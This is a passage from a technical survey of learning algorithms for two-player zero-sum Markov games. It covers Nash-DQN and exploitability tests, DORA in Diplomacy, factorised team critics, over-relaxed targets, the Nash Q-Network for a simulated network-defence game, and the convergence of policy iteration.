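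Zhang's simplified bound depends less favourably on the number of actions and the discount factor. The bound on the gap is proportional to $A+B$ and to $(1-\gamma)^{-9/4}$, so the play needed for a given gap grows with the fourth power of $A+B$ and the ninth power of $1/(1-\gamma)$. With 50 actions each, $(A+B)^4$ is already $10^8$. The players also need to know how many actions the opponent has, because the step sizes depend on $A+B$.

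The result also assumes that play reaches every state from every other within a bounded expected time, whatever stationary policies the players use. Littman's soccer game violates this assumption because two players who always stand still never leave their squares. Chen and colleagues' 2023 analysis assumes only that some pair of policies keeps play returning to every state at irregular intervals.

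### What a joint-action table buys and costs

The proofs for decentralised Q-learning and ARTD show that a zero-sum learner can converge without storing a joint-action table or seeing the opponent's actions. If each player has 50 actions, a decentralised Q-learner stores 52 numbers per state: 50 action values, a state value and a count. A minimax-Q learner stores 2,500 Q-values per state and has to solve a 50-by-50 matrix game after each move.

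However, learners with a joint-action table need weaker assumptions about how the opponent behaves during training. Minimax-Q requires only that every joint action keeps occurring, whereas the equilibrium guarantees for V-learning, decentralised Q-learning and ARTD require both players to run the prescribed algorithm. If only one player does, decentralised Q-learning and ARTD are guaranteed to learn only a best response, and only if the opponent's policy converges.

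Zhang notes that faster last-iterate rates are possible when players observe their opponent's actions, and cites two 2026 papers on zero-sum games with this kind of feedback. Among the algorithms that learn from episodes, Nash-VI combines the best dependence on the horizon with an output that is easy to store and run. It also limits how badly the players do during training, because the average duality gap of the policies they play falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{K}$. Liu and colleagues point out that Bai and colleagues' algorithms have no such guarantee, so their exploration policies can be arbitrarily poor.

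It is less clear whether the number of episodes a method with a joint-action table needs must grow with $AB$, the number of action pairs. *V-Learning* states that algorithms based on value iteration or Q-learning require at least $H^3SAB/\epsilon^2$ episodes. Liu and colleagues, however, describe the gap between $AB$ and $A+B$ for Nash-VI as open. Their proof that the $AB$ factor is unavoidable covers only reward-free learning, where the players explore first and find out the rewards afterwards. In that setting, every algorithm needs at least $H^2SAB/\epsilon^2$ episodes on some games.

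In reward-free learning, any joint action might turn out to matter, so it is not enough to learn how one's own actions fare against a particular opponent. But one round of exploration can be reused for many games. Liu and colleagues' reward-free algorithm, VI-Zero, learns a model from which one can compute approximate equilibria for $N$ reward functions, using about $H^4SAB \log N/\epsilon^2$ episodes in total. Going from ten reward functions to a thousand only triples this number, whereas starting again for each one would take a hundred times as many episodes. They give the example of robotics, where the physics stays the same while the tasks change.

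## Deep Q-networks that solve a matrix game for every target

The learners in the previous sections store separate numbers for every state they visit. A video game has too many states for that, and most never occur twice in training. A neural network can estimate values for new states by generalising from similar ones. To replace minimax-Q's table, the network takes the state as input and outputs $A \times B$ values, one for each joint action. These values form the stage game at that state, which a linear program can solve as before.

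Such methods are modelled on the deep Q-network (DQN), a single-agent algorithm that learned to play Atari games. DQN adds a replay buffer and a target network to Q-learning. The replay buffer stores past transitions and supplies random batches of them, so that the network does not train on long runs of nearly identical transitions. The target network, a copy of the Q-network whose weights stay fixed between updates, computes the targets.

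*A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2020) explains why the second network is needed. The expected squared error between a Q-value and a sampled target is the squared distance from the Q-value to the average target, plus the variance of the target. If the same weights produced the Q-value and the target, minimising the error would also reduce the variance, for example by making the values of different next states more alike than they really are. When a frozen copy produces the target, the variance doesn't depend on the weights being trained, so training only fits the average target.

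### One training step of Nash-DQN

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies* (Ding, Su and colleagues, 2022) introduces Nash-DQN, which combines DQN with an equilibrium solver. One program controls both players during training.

1. With probability $\varepsilon$, both players act uniformly at random. Otherwise the program solves the matrix $Q_\phi(s,\cdot,\cdot)$ and draws each player's action from the equilibrium strategies.
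2. The program stores the transition $(s,a,b,r,s')$ in the replay buffer.
3. It draws a random batch of stored transitions. For each one, it solves the target network's matrix at $s'$ for an equilibrium $(\hat\mu,\hat\nu)$ and forms the target $y = r + \gamma\,\hat\mu^{\top} Q_{\text{target}}(s')\,\hat\nu$. If the game ended, the target is just $r$.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the weights $\phi$ to reduce the sum of $(Q_\phi(s,a,b) - y)^2$ over the batch.
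5. After a fixed number of updates, 1,000 in the experiments, the program copies $\phi$ into the target network.

Suppose the target network's matrix at $s'$ has rows $(2,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, with value 0.2. If the reward was 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is 1.198. If the network predicts 0.9 for the stored joint action, the update raises that output. Minimax-Q would change only that entry in its Q-table, but here the update also shifts the other three outputs at $s$ and the outputs at every other state, because they all share the same weights.

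As in Littman's experiments, the players explore by making some moves at random, but here the share of random moves shrinks during training. In the video-game tests, $\varepsilon$ fell exponentially from 1 with a time constant of 5 million steps. Training lasted 50,000 episodes of up to 300 steps, or 15 million steps in all, so about a third of the moves were random. The replay buffer held 100,000 transitions, or about the last 333 episodes.

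### Adding an exploiter

In plain Nash-DQN, both players follow the same estimates, so they find mistakes in them only by chance. Ding and colleagues therefore tested a variant with a second network, $\tilde{Q}_\psi(s,a,b)$, which estimates the main agent's expected return against a best response. The main agent still plays the equilibrium strategy $\mu$ from its own matrix. Its opponent, the exploiter, plays the action that minimises $\mu^{\top}\tilde{Q}_\psi$.

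The two networks learn from the same transitions but have different targets. The main network keeps the target $y$ from step 3. The exploiter's target is

$$\tilde{y} = r + \gamma \min_{b}\, \hat\mu^{\top}\tilde{Q}_{\text{target}}(s',\cdot,b),$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the main agent's strategy at the next state. If both networks hold the same matrix there, the two targets are equal, because $\hat\mu$ guarantees exactly the value of that matrix. They separate when the exploiter's network predicts a weakness. In the example above, $\hat\mu$ plays the first row with probability 0.4. If the exploiter's matrix has −2 instead of −1 in the top right corner, the second column holds the main agent to −0.2, and the exploiter's target is lower by about 0.4.

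The exploiter's estimates affect the main network's training only by changing which situations reach the replay buffer. They steer play towards positions where the main agent seems to do badly, but they are not used in the main network's targets. The variant trains an equilibrium strategy for only one of the two players.

### What the convergence theory still covers

Nash-DQN becomes a version of Nash-VI, the model-based algorithm from the previous section, if the network is a table, every batch contains all the data so far, gradient descent runs to the minimum, and the target network updates at every step. Ding and colleagues cite the polynomial sample bound for Nash-VI to justify Nash-DQN. But that bound requires optimistic exploration, and Nash-DQN explores at random, so the bound would not apply even if the network were a table.

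The contraction argument also fails with a network. In each round of training, computing exact targets still shrinks the largest error by a factor of $\gamma$, but fitting the network to those targets minimises an average squared error, which can make the largest error bigger.

For example, suppose a game has two states and no rewards, and every joint action leads to the second state. The network has a single weight $w$, and outputs $w$ for every joint action in the first state and $2w$ in the second. The correct weight is 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, all the targets equal $0.9 \times 2w = 1.8w$. With equal numbers of samples from both states, the least-squares fit to these targets gives a new weight of $(1.8w + 2 \times 1.8w)/5 = 1.08w$. The error grows by 8% in every round, whereas in a table it would shrink by 10%. Fan and colleagues cite a 1995 proof by Baird that such instability can arise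 even when the estimate is linear in its weights.

Error bounds are still possible under further assumptions. Fan and colleagues proposed Minimax-DQN, which computes its targets with a linear program as Nash-DQN does, and analysed it by extending their results for single-agent DQN. Their analysis replaces the replay buffer with independent samples from a fixed distribution, which must adequately cover everything any sequence of policies might reach. It also assumes that each round of training finds the best possible fit, and that applying the exact update to any network in the chosen class gives a smooth function that the same class can approximate closely. The one-weight network above violates this last assumption because its targets are equal in the two states, but its outputs can be equal only when both are zero.

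For single-agent DQN, the bound has two parts. The algorithmic error after $K$ rounds is at most $4\gamma^{K+1}R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, values can be as large as 100, and this error bound falls below 1 after about 1,050 rounds. The statistical error comes from the limited number of samples and does not shrink with more rounds. In the simplest case it falls as $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+t)}$, apart from logarithmic factors, where $n$ is the number of samples per round, $\beta$ measures smoothness and $t$ is the number of inputs. With $\beta = 1$ and ten inputs, halving the statistical error requires 4,096 times as many samples per round.

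Fan and colleagues prove the same two kinds of convergence for Minimax-DQN. These results show that solving a matrix game for every target is compatible with function approximation in principle. They don't cover how Nash-DQN trains, with a few gradient steps at a time on a buffer of recent play.

### How errors in the values become exploitability

The exploitability bound stated earlier for minimax-Q also holds when the Q-values come from a network. To derive it, suppose that all the Q-values are within $e$ of the true $Q^*$. Let $\mu$ be the strategy that the linear program returns at each state. Against any action $b$ of the opponent,

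$$\sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\,Q^*(s,a,b) \;\ge\; \sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a,b) - e \;\ge\; \operatorname{val}\big(Q(s,\cdot,\cdot)\big) - e \;\ge\; V^*(s) - 2e.$$

The first step replaces true values with estimates, which introduces an error of at most $e$. The second holds because $\mu$ is optimal for the estimated matrix. The third uses the inequality from Shapley's contraction proof, which shows that the two matrices' values differ by at most $e$. So playing $\mu$ for one move and optimally afterwards loses at most $2e$.

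Now let the player use $\mu$ forever against a best response, and let $L$ be the largest shortfall from $V^*$ at any state. The player loses at most $2e$ on the current move and at most $L$, discounted by $\gamma$, from the next state on. Therefore

$$L \le 2e + \gamma L, \qquad\text{so}\qquad L \le \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

The same holds for the minimiser. At $\gamma = 0.99$, each player's exploitability can be up to $200e$, and the duality gap up to $400e$. An error of 0.01 in the Q-values would be hard to see in a training curve, but it is enough to allow a loss of two points per player.

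In a large game nobody can measure $e$ directly, because $Q^*$ is unknown. The training loss depends instead on the distance between each Q-value and its target. If every Q-value is within $\delta$ of the exact target computed from the same Q-values, then $e \le \delta + \gamma e$. This gives $e \le \delta/(1-\gamma)$ and an exploitability of at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$, or $20{,}000\,\delta$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. The loss is also an average over the buffer, so it can be small even when $\delta$ is large in situations that the buffer rarely contains. An opponent looking for weaknesses would steer towards those situations, so researchers have to test a deep learner's exploitability by playing against it.

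### Tests on random tabular games

Ding and colleagues compared their methods with four others. All four repeatedly train a new policy with DQN against a fixed opponent, but they differ in which opponent they use.

- Self-play uses the other player's latest policy.
- Fictitious self-play (FSP) uses an equal mixture of the other player's past policies.
- Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) approximates this mixture with a network trained to imitate past behaviour.
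- Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) uses an equilibrium mixture of past policies. To find it, the program plays the stored policies against each other and solves the matrix of results.

These methods treat a complete policy as a single action in a matrix game. Ding and colleagues argue that this is inefficient because the number of policies grows exponentially with the size of the game. In a game with six states, six actions per player and six steps, each player has $6^{36}$, or about $10^{28}$, deterministic policies, while the joint-action table has only 1,296 entries.

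The first tests used two random games, one of this size and one with three states, three actions and three steps. After training, a new DQN trained for 30,000 episodes to exploit each frozen policy. In his dissertation, Ding estimates exploitability by adjusting the exploiter's rewards for the value of each game.

| Method | Smaller game | Larger game |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.448 | 1.239 |
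| FSP | 0.379 | 0.694 |
| NFSP | 0.317 | 0.379 |
| PSRO | 0.134 | 0.569 |
| Nash-DQN | 0.096 | 0.017 |
| Nash-DQN with exploiter | 0.020 | 0.071 |
| Exact equilibrium | −0.027 | −0.082 |

The last row provides a check on the test itself. An exact equilibrium has an exploitability of zero, so the exploiter came within about 0.03 and 0.08 of a best response in the two games. Average rewards over 1,000 episodes have standard errors of roughly 0.02 to 0.05, so Nash-DQN's advantage over PSRO in the smaller game could be due to chance. In the larger game, both versions of Nash-DQN clearly outperform every other method.

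### Six video games

The main experiments used five two-player Atari games and SlimeVolley, a simple volleyball game. Each method trained for 50,000 episodes. DQN exploiters then trained from scratch for 10,000 episodes against the frozen policies. The table shows the exploiters' best smoothed scores, so a lower score means the method was harder to exploit.

| Game | Self-play | FSP | NFSP | PSRO | Nash-DQN | With exploiter |
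|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlimeVolley | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.58 | −0.03 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| Boxing | 68.89 | 89.30 | 27.63 | 85.20 | −74.57 | 36.92 |
| Double Dunk | 5.75 | 6.03 | 2.61 | 6.95 | −0.25 | 1.76 |
| Pong | 4.84 | 5.34 | 3.59 | 5.02 | −1.72 | 0.43 |
| Tennis | 4.35 | 2.87 | 3.11 | 3.48 | −0.35 | 1.88 |
| Surround | 1.64 | 1.77 | 1.32 | 1.71 | 1.03 | 1.33 |

Exploiters scored lowest against Nash-DQN in all five Atari games. In Pong, they beat the other four methods by 3.59 to 5.34 points but lost to Nash-DQN by 1.72. Every method remained exploitable in Surround, and Ding and colleagues think that game would require better exploration. The variant with an exploiter did worse than plain Nash-DQN in every game except SlimeVolley, so these results give little support to the idea that the exploiter helps exploration.

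In Boxing, self-play sometimes produced a policy that hid in a corner and avoided all contact. This worked against opponents that never found the corner, but an exploiter that learned to reach it scored heavily. The Nash-DQN policies usually approached their opponent and fought.

Ding and colleagues say that all six games are symmetric, which means that their value is zero. A best response never scores below zero on average, because an exploiter could average zero by copying the policy it faces. The DQN that lost to Nash-DQN by 74.57 points in Boxing was therefore at least 74.57 points short of a best response. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their exploiters are weaker than optimal ones, but also take the negative scores as a sign that the policies are extremely hard to exploit. The scores show that the policies are hard for a newly trained DQN to exploit, but they don't put an upper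 limit on what a better opponent could gain.

When the exploiters trained for 50,000 episodes instead of 10,000, they learned to exploit the policies for Double Dunk, but not those for the other four games in the longer test.

The setting was also easier than ordinary Atari play. To save computing time, Ding and colleagues cut episodes off after 300 steps in both training and testing. The network's input was the console's memory instead of the screen image. In their one test with full-length games, on Boxing, Nash-DQN again did best.

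It is unclear how far the scores depend on choosing the best training run. According to the main text, the table above shows the best-performing models, but according to an appendix, it shows averages over all runs. The appendix lists the best results separately, including −3.336 in Pong and 0.904 in Surround, two numbers that also appear in the main table of Ding's dissertation. Nash-DQN leads the other methods in the Atari games in all three tables, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

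### The cost of calling a solver for every sample

Minimax-Q solves only one linear program per move. When a network computes the matrices, each update changes them at every state, so stored solutions soon go out of date. Nash-DQN therefore solves one matrix game to choose each pair of actions and another for every transition in the batch.

Ding and colleagues timed several solvers on random six-by-six matrices on a laptop. The fastest reliable one, ECOS, took 0.0015 seconds per matrix. A solver that lists every equilibrium took 0.751 seconds, about 500 times as long, and some standard packages failed on certain matrices. An iterative method called multiplicative weights may be faster than ECOS when it solves a whole batch in parallel, but its answers are less accurate. Ding and colleagues found that accuracy was critical in games with many steps.

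If each of 15 million moves leads to one update on a batch of 128, solving all the matrices one after another at 1.5 milliseconds each takes about 33 days. Parallel processors shorten this time but don't reduce the total computation. Ding and colleagues name the repeated solving as a limitation of their method. The agent must also solve a matrix for every move it plays after training.

### When the matrix is too large to write down

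In some games the matrix was too large for the network to output. In the board game Diplomacy, players write orders for all their units and reveal them simultaneously, and a player often has more than $10^{20}$ possible actions per turn. In 2021, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues introduced deep Nash value iteration in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*. The method solves a small part of each stage game. Their tests included a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria.

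1. A proposal network suggests actions for each player, and the program keeps the most likely ones as candidates.
2. For each pair of candidates, the program simulates the turn, and a value network evaluates the resulting position. These values fill a small matrix.
3. An iterative method called regret matching finds an approximate equilibrium. It plays the matrix game repeatedly and favours actions that would have earned more than the strategy it was using.
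4. The program looks for good actions outside the matrix. It changes the orders in one area of the map, adds the change that does best against the current equilibrium, and solves the matrix again.
5. Training moves the value network towards the equilibrium's value and the proposal network towards its strategies.

A state-value network is enough here because the program can use the game's rules to compute the position that follows each joint action. Nash-DQN has no model of the transitions, so it needs a Q-value for every joint action.

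The fourth step is necessary because a strategy that solves the small matrix may do badly against actions outside it. In the two-by-two game with rows $(2,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, suppose the minimiser's second column is missing from the candidates. The maximiser then always plays the first row and expects 2, but the minimiser can hold it to −1 by playing the second column. Bakhtin and colleagues show a position in which France looks safe against all but two of Austria's actions, and random sampling finds one of those two about once in a million tries. Adding the search raised the agent's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from 927 to 1,023. An agent whose search picked new orders at random from the whole map reached only 956.

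The finished agent, DORA, beat top human players, averaging 87% of the points over 26 games, or 78% after a correction for luck. But it was easy to exploit. An exploiter that learned from scratch, treating DORA as part of the environment, won 77.0% of its games. Another that started from DORA's networks and continued training towards a best response won 90.5%. The second exploiter's win rate fell to 85.8% when DORA also used the search for extra actions while playing.

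These results show that an agent can beat the best humans and still lose nine games in ten to an opponent trained against it. They also show how much an estimate of exploitability depends on the exploiter. In the video-game tests, Ding and colleagues used only exploiters trained from scratch, the type that did worse against DORA. An exploiter that began as a copy of the Nash-DQN policy would have started with an even score in Boxing instead of losing by 75 points.

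### Factorised critics for two teams

The matrix also becomes too large when each side is a team. With three agents per team and five actions per agent, each team has 125 joint actions, and the matrix has 15,625 entries. *FM3Q* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) avoids the matrix by giving each agent its own small Q-function. In this example, the six agents need only 30 outputs in total.

A mixing network combines the agents' Q-values into a single joint value, $Q_{\text{tot}}$. The mixing weights depend on the state and are never negative, and the second team's Q-values enter with a minus sign. $Q_{\text{tot}}$ is therefore non-decreasing in the first team's Q-values and non-increasing in the second team's. If each agent picks the action with its own highest Q-value, the joint action is a saddle point of $Q_{\text{tot}}$, so neither training nor play requires a linear program.

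However, FM3Q can represent only stage games in which nobody needs to randomise, because each agent's best action is the same whatever the other team does. It therefore cannot represent rock, paper, scissors, where the best action depends on the opponent's choice.

FM3Q's structure does not fit the two-by-two game. With one agent per team and all four joint actions equally common, the closest matrix it can represent has rows $(2,-\tfrac13)$ and $(-\tfrac13,-\tfrac13)$. The value of this matrix is $-1/3$, whereas the game's true value is $1/5$, and the maximiser always plays the first row. An opponent who answers with the second column reduces the maximiser's payoff to $-1$, so the policy's exploitability is 1.2. The policy that chose both rows equally often had an exploitability of 0.2.

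Hu and colleagues prove that FM3Q converges to the correct joint values if both teams use deterministic policies and the saddle-point condition holds. Their proof assumes an exact fit to every target, so it applies only if the stage games formed by the targets also have deterministic saddle points. They acknowledge this restriction and say they prefer strong policies from limited data to accurate equilibria. They report that FM3Q outperformed the alternatives in a two-against-two version of Pong, a three-against-three contest to get close to a target, and a simulated robot battle. These experiments test playing strength in games where mixing may matter little, so they do not show how well FM3Q would play a game like soccer, where every deterministic attack has a perfect defence.

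They also recommend a much larger replay buffer than Nash-DQN's, if possible one that keeps all past play. In games where strategies beat each other in cycles, a small buffer holds only the latest part of the cycle, so the learner may solve a game that leaves out the earlier strategies.

### Over-relaxed targets

*Deep SOR Minimax Q-learning for Two-player Zero-sum Game*, from November 2025, keeps the matrix game but changes the target to speed up learning. SOR stands for successive over-relaxation, a method from numerical analysis that takes longer steps than the plain update would. With a relaxation parameter $w \ge 1$, the target becomes

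$$y = w\big(r + \gamma V(s')\big) + (1-w)\,V(s).$$

Setting $w = 1$ gives the usual target. For larger $w$, the correct solution satisfies $Q_w(s,a,b) - V^*(s) = w\,\big(Q^*(s,a,b) - V^*(s)\big)$. Each entry is then $w$ times as far from the state's value, which changes neither the value of the matrix nor the optimal strategies.

The gain in speed depends on how often the game stays in the same state. In the exact update, the current estimate of $V(s)$ has total weight $1 - w + w\gamma P(s \mid s,a,b)$. If this weight is never negative, each round multiplies the error by at most $1 - w(1-\gamma)$, which is smaller than $\gamma$ when $w > 1$. Suppose $\gamma = 0.95$ and every joint action leaves the state unchanged at least half the time. Then $w can be as large as 1.90, which lowers the factor from 0.95 to 0.905.

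If some joint action always changes the state, however, the weight is negative for every $w$ above 1, and the contraction guarantee no longer holds. One example in grid soccer is a step into an empty square while the opponent stands still. With $w = 1.2$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, one round of exact updates can increase the largest error by a factor of 1.34. The method may still converge in such a game, but the usual proof does not apply.

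The paper proves that the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps when the Q-function is linear in its weights. The proof assumes that the update is a contraction, which is false for the one-weight network discussed earlier, even though that network is linear. The theorem does not cover the neural network used in the experiments.

The experiments used Littman's soccer game and a game in which a guard tries to catch an invader before it reaches a door. Each game had a 49-state version and a 121-state version. The baseline was the same algorithm with $w = 1$, and the other runs used six values of $w$ from 1.2 to 2.5.

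| Game | Loss at $w=1$ | Lowest loss with $w>1$ | Highest loss with $w>1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard–invader, 49 states | 0.862 | 0.143 ($w=1.7$) | 0.321 ($w=2.3$) |
| Guard–invader, 121 states | 0.102 | 0.050 ($w=1.2$) | 0.140 ($w=2.3$) |
| Soccer, 49 states | 0.140 | 0.026 ($w=1.2$) | 0.047 ($w=2.3$) |
| Soccer, 121 states | 0.177 | 0.021 ($w=1.2$) | 0.356 ($w=2.0$) |

A well-chosen $w$ reduced the final loss in all four games, and a badly chosen one doubled it in the larger soccer game. The loss measures how closely the network fits its own targets, and those targets change with $w$, so a lower loss does not mean that a network is closer to the true values. The paper also plots Q-values during training but reports no exploitability. The games have at most 121 states, so Shapley's value iteration could have solved them almost exactly, and the duality gap of every trained policy could have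 been computed without training an exploiter.

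## The Nash Q-Network: policies trained to copy the critic's equilibria

An agent trained with Nash-DQN has to solve a matrix game for every move, even after training, and it needs the full state to build the matrix. The Nash Q-Network removes both requirements by training a policy network for each player to copy the equilibrium strategies that the solver computes. After training, each player acts from its own observation, without the critic or the solver.

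In *Nash Q-Network for Multi-Agent Cybersecurity Simulation*, Xie, Koh and colleagues (2025) designed the method for a game in which Blue defends a computer network and Red attacks it. Blue maximises its reward, and Red's reward is always the negative of Blue's.

### The three phases of training

1. Both players act in many copies of the game at once, drawing their actions from their current policy networks. The program records what each player observed and did, the rewards, and which actions were legal.
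2. The program trains a centralised critic. This network takes both players' observations, $s_B$ and $s_R$, and outputs a matrix $Q_\phi(s_B,s_R)$ with one entry for each joint action. Gradient descent moves the entry for the joint action that the players took towards the target $y$ below.
3. The program solves the critic's matrix at each sampled pair of observations for an equilibrium $(\sigma_B,\sigma_R)$. It then adjusts Blue's policy network $\pi_B$ to reduce the cross-entropy $-\sum_a \sigma_B(a)\log \pi_B(a \mid s_B)$, and does the same for Red.

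The three phases then repeat. The target in the second phase is

$$y = r + \gamma \sum_{a,b} \pi_B(a \mid s_B')\,\pi_R(b \mid s_R')\,Q_\phi(s_B',s_R',a,b),$$

where $s_B'$ and $s_R'$ are the next observations.

Rewards affect the policies only through the critic. For a fixed equilibrium strategy, the cross-entropy is smallest when the policy equals that strategy, but it penalises small differences only weakly. In the two-by-two game with rows $(2,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, the maximiser should play the first row with probability 2/5. A policy that plays both rows equally often has a cross-entropy of 0.693, only 0.02 above the minimum of 0.673, but its exploitability is 0.2, equal to the value of the game.

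If a matrix has several equilibria, the solver may return different ones at different times, and the policy network will learn a mixture of them. This is harmless in a zero-sum game, because a mixture of optimal strategies is also optimal. Each policy receives only its own player's observation, but the strategy it copies depends on both players' observations, which is a harder problem.

### A target that follows current play

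Nash-DQN values the next state at the equilibrium value of its matrix, while the Nash Q-Network averages the matrix over the players' current policies. Suppose the next state's matrix is the two-by-two game above, the reward is 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$. Nash-DQN's target is 1.198, whatever the policies are. If both players currently choose their first action 90% of the time, the Nash Q-Network's target is 2.44. If Red then switches to choosing its second action 90% of the time, the target falls to 0.46.

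The critic therefore estimates what each joint action is worth if both players keep their current policies. Xie and colleagues chose this target because they expected equilibrium-based targets to be volatile early in training. This argument is weaker for zero-sum games than for general-sum ones, because a small change in a zero-sum matrix can change the equilibrium strategies abruptly but changes the value only slightly. Xie and colleagues report no experiment that compares the two targets. A clearer advantage is that averaging a matrix takes far less computation than solving it.

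Suppose training has fully converged, so that the critic correctly evaluates the current policies and these policies form an equilibrium of the critic's matrix at every state. The average Q-value under these policies at each state is then the value of that state's matrix, so the Q-values satisfy Shapley's equations and the policies are a Nash equilibrium of the whole game. This argument assumes that both players see the full state.

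However, the new target removes the reason to expect training to converge. Minimax-Q's updates move towards a fixed point that depends only on the game, whereas here the critic moves towards the value of the current policies, which changes whenever the policies do.

### Policy iteration and its cycle

Replacing the networks with tables shows what can go wrong. Suppose the critic evaluates the current policies exactly before they change, and the policies then copy the new equilibria exactly. The method becomes an algorithm that Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak (1969), in *Algorithms for Stochastic Games with Geometrical Interpretation*, proposed for games with known rules:

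1. Compute $V^{\mu,\nu}$, the value of the current pair of policies, by solving a system of linear equations.
2. Build the stage game at each state from these values, solve it, and let both players adopt their equilibrium strategies.

This extends policy iteration, a standard algorithm for single-agent problems. With one agent, each new policy is at least as good as the last, and the algorithm reaches an optimal policy after finitely many rounds. Winnicki and Srikant (2023), in *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning In Zero-Sum Markov Games*, call the two-player version naive policy iteration and say its convergence had been an open question for at least 53 years. Van der Wal showed in 1978 that it does not converge in every game, so the open question was whether it converges for some broad class of games.

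Even a game with one state can produce a cycle. The discount factor is 0.75, and the table shows the maximiser's reward for each joint action and whether the game continues.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0, game ends | 3, game continues |
| **Row 2** | −3, game continues | −3, game continues |

With an estimate $V$ for the state, the stage game has rows $(0,\ 3+0.75V)$ and $(-3+0.75V,\ -3+0.75V)$. The state's true value is 0. The maximiser should play row 1 and the minimiser column 1, which ends the game at once.

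Suppose the players begin with row 1 and column 2. They collect 3 on every move, so the exact value of this pair is $3/(1-0.75) = 12$. The next two rounds are as follows.

| Current estimate | Stage game | Equilibrium | Value of the stage game | Value of playing the equilibrium forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | (0, 12), (6, 6) | Row 2 | 6 | −12 |
| −12 | (0, −6), (−12, −12) | Row 1, column 2 | −6 | 12 |

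When the estimate is 12, the maximiser prefers row 2 because it expects to lose 3 now and then have a position worth 12. But the new policy also plays row 2 on every later move, so the maximiser loses 3 each time and the policy is worth −12. When the estimate is −12, the minimiser would rather lose 3 and continue than end the game, because it expects the next position to be very bad for the maximiser. But continuing forever loses the minimiser 12, so the estimate returns to 12 and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

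Shapley's value iteration uses the fourth column instead of the fifth. It also starts with an estimated future value of 12, but it updates the estimate one move at a time. The successive estimates are 12, 6, 1.5 and 0, and they stay at 0 from then on.

The policies in the cycle are far from an equilibrium. Row 2 guarantees the maximiser only −12, and a maximiser who always plays row 1 gets 12 against column 2. If the solver returns column 1 for the minimiser in the first round, the duality gap is 12 in every round.

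Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak observed that their algorithm is a form of Newton's method, which replaces a curve with a tangent line and solves the simpler problem. In this example, the curve is the stage game's value as a function of $V$, which equals $3+0.75V$ below −4, 0 between −4 and 4, and $-3+0.75V$ above 4. Newton's method extends the current piece until it equals $V$, which happens at 12 for the first piece and at −12 for the third.

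Bertsekas (2021), in *Distributed Asynchronous Policy Iteration for Sequential Zero-Sum Games and Minimax Control*, explains the difference from the single-agent case by how the curve bends. When only one player chooses, it bends in one direction, and Newton's method converges. With two players, it can bend both ways, as it does here at −4 and 4. In this game, the algorithm still finds the true value in one round from any estimate strictly between −4 and 4, so you would not see the problem if you started from the usual value of 0.

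When naive policy iteration converges, it usually takes few rounds, and Bertsekas cites computational studies in which it was much faster than competing methods. Researchers kept trying to fix it because of this speed.

### Hoffman and Karp's version

Hoffman and Karp had published a version that does converge in 1966. It evaluates only one player's policy, against an opponent that plays a best response. From the maximiser's side, it works like this:

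1. Hold the maximiser's policy $\mu_k$ fixed and compute its value against a best response, $V_k = V^{\mu_k,\dagger}$.
2. Solve the stage games built from $V_k$, and let the maximiser adopt its equilibrium strategies as $\mu_{k+1}$.

The pseudocode in *Efficient exploration of zero-sum stochastic games* (2020) reverses the roles by fixing the minimiser's strategies and computing the maximiser's best response.

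The values can no longer alternate, because each policy guarantees at least as much as the one before. Write $TV_k$ for one round of Shapley's update. The old policy $\mu_k$ guarantees $V_k$ in the stage games, so their values $TV_k$ are at least $V_k$. Playing $\mu_{k+1}$ for one move, with $V_k$ as the value of the next state, guarantees $TV_k$. Repeating this argument for the moves that follow shows that playing $\mu_{k+1}$ forever guarantees at least $TV_k$ too. No policy guarantees more than the value of the game, so

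$$V_k \;\le\; TV_k \;\le\; V_{k+1} \;\le\; V^*.$$

Shapley's update shrinks the largest error by a factor of $\gamma$, and $V_{k+1}$ lies between $TV_k$ and $V^*$, so the error shrinks by at least as much.

In the one-state game, an initial estimate of 12 again leads to row 2, which is worth −12. The estimate of −12 then leads to row 1. But the best response to row 1 is column 1, not column 2, so the new value is 0 and the algorithm has finished.

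Hoffman and Karp's version takes more computation in the first step, because it must solve a complete single-agent decision problem, while naive policy iteration solves only a system of linear equations. Winnicki and Srikant cite a result that Hoffman and Karp's version may have to solve a number of such decision problems proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)$.

Averaging the critic's target over Blue's policy only, and taking the minimum over Red's actions, would bring the Nash Q-Network closer to this version. The exploiter network in Nash-DQN uses a target of this form. This change would give Blue's policy a firmer basis, but training a robust Red as well would require a second critic.

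### Can small steps avoid the cycle?

The Nash Q-Network evaluates its policies only partially before changing them, and the policies copy the equilibria only approximately. Xie and colleagues update the critic with six passes over each batch of play, and they change the policies gradually by gradient descent. In the one-state game, approximations like these can be enough to prevent the cycle.

The first case is a critic that makes only a few rounds of evaluation between exact policy changes. With one round, the average over the new policies is the value of the stage game, so the method is Shapley's value iteration. With two rounds, the estimates go from 12 to 1.5 and then to 0. With four, they go from 12 to −4.4, then 6.8, then −6.0, and settle into a smaller cycle between about 6.2 and −6.2.

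Now suppose the critic evaluates the policies fully, but each policy moves only a tenth of the way towards its equilibrium strategy. If the solver returns column 1 whenever the minimiser has a choice, the estimates go from 12 to 6.7, 3.8 and 3.1, and then decline to 0.

These calculations show that partial updates can work, but they do not prove that such updates work in other games. A well-known attempt at a general proof, published by Filar and Tolwinski in 1991, was wrong. It claimed that their method always converges. The method keeps the direction of each change in naive policy iteration but shortens the step until the sum of the squared differences between each state's estimate and Shapley's update of it falls by enough. This fixes the one-state game immediately, because half of the step from 12 to −12 ends at 0.

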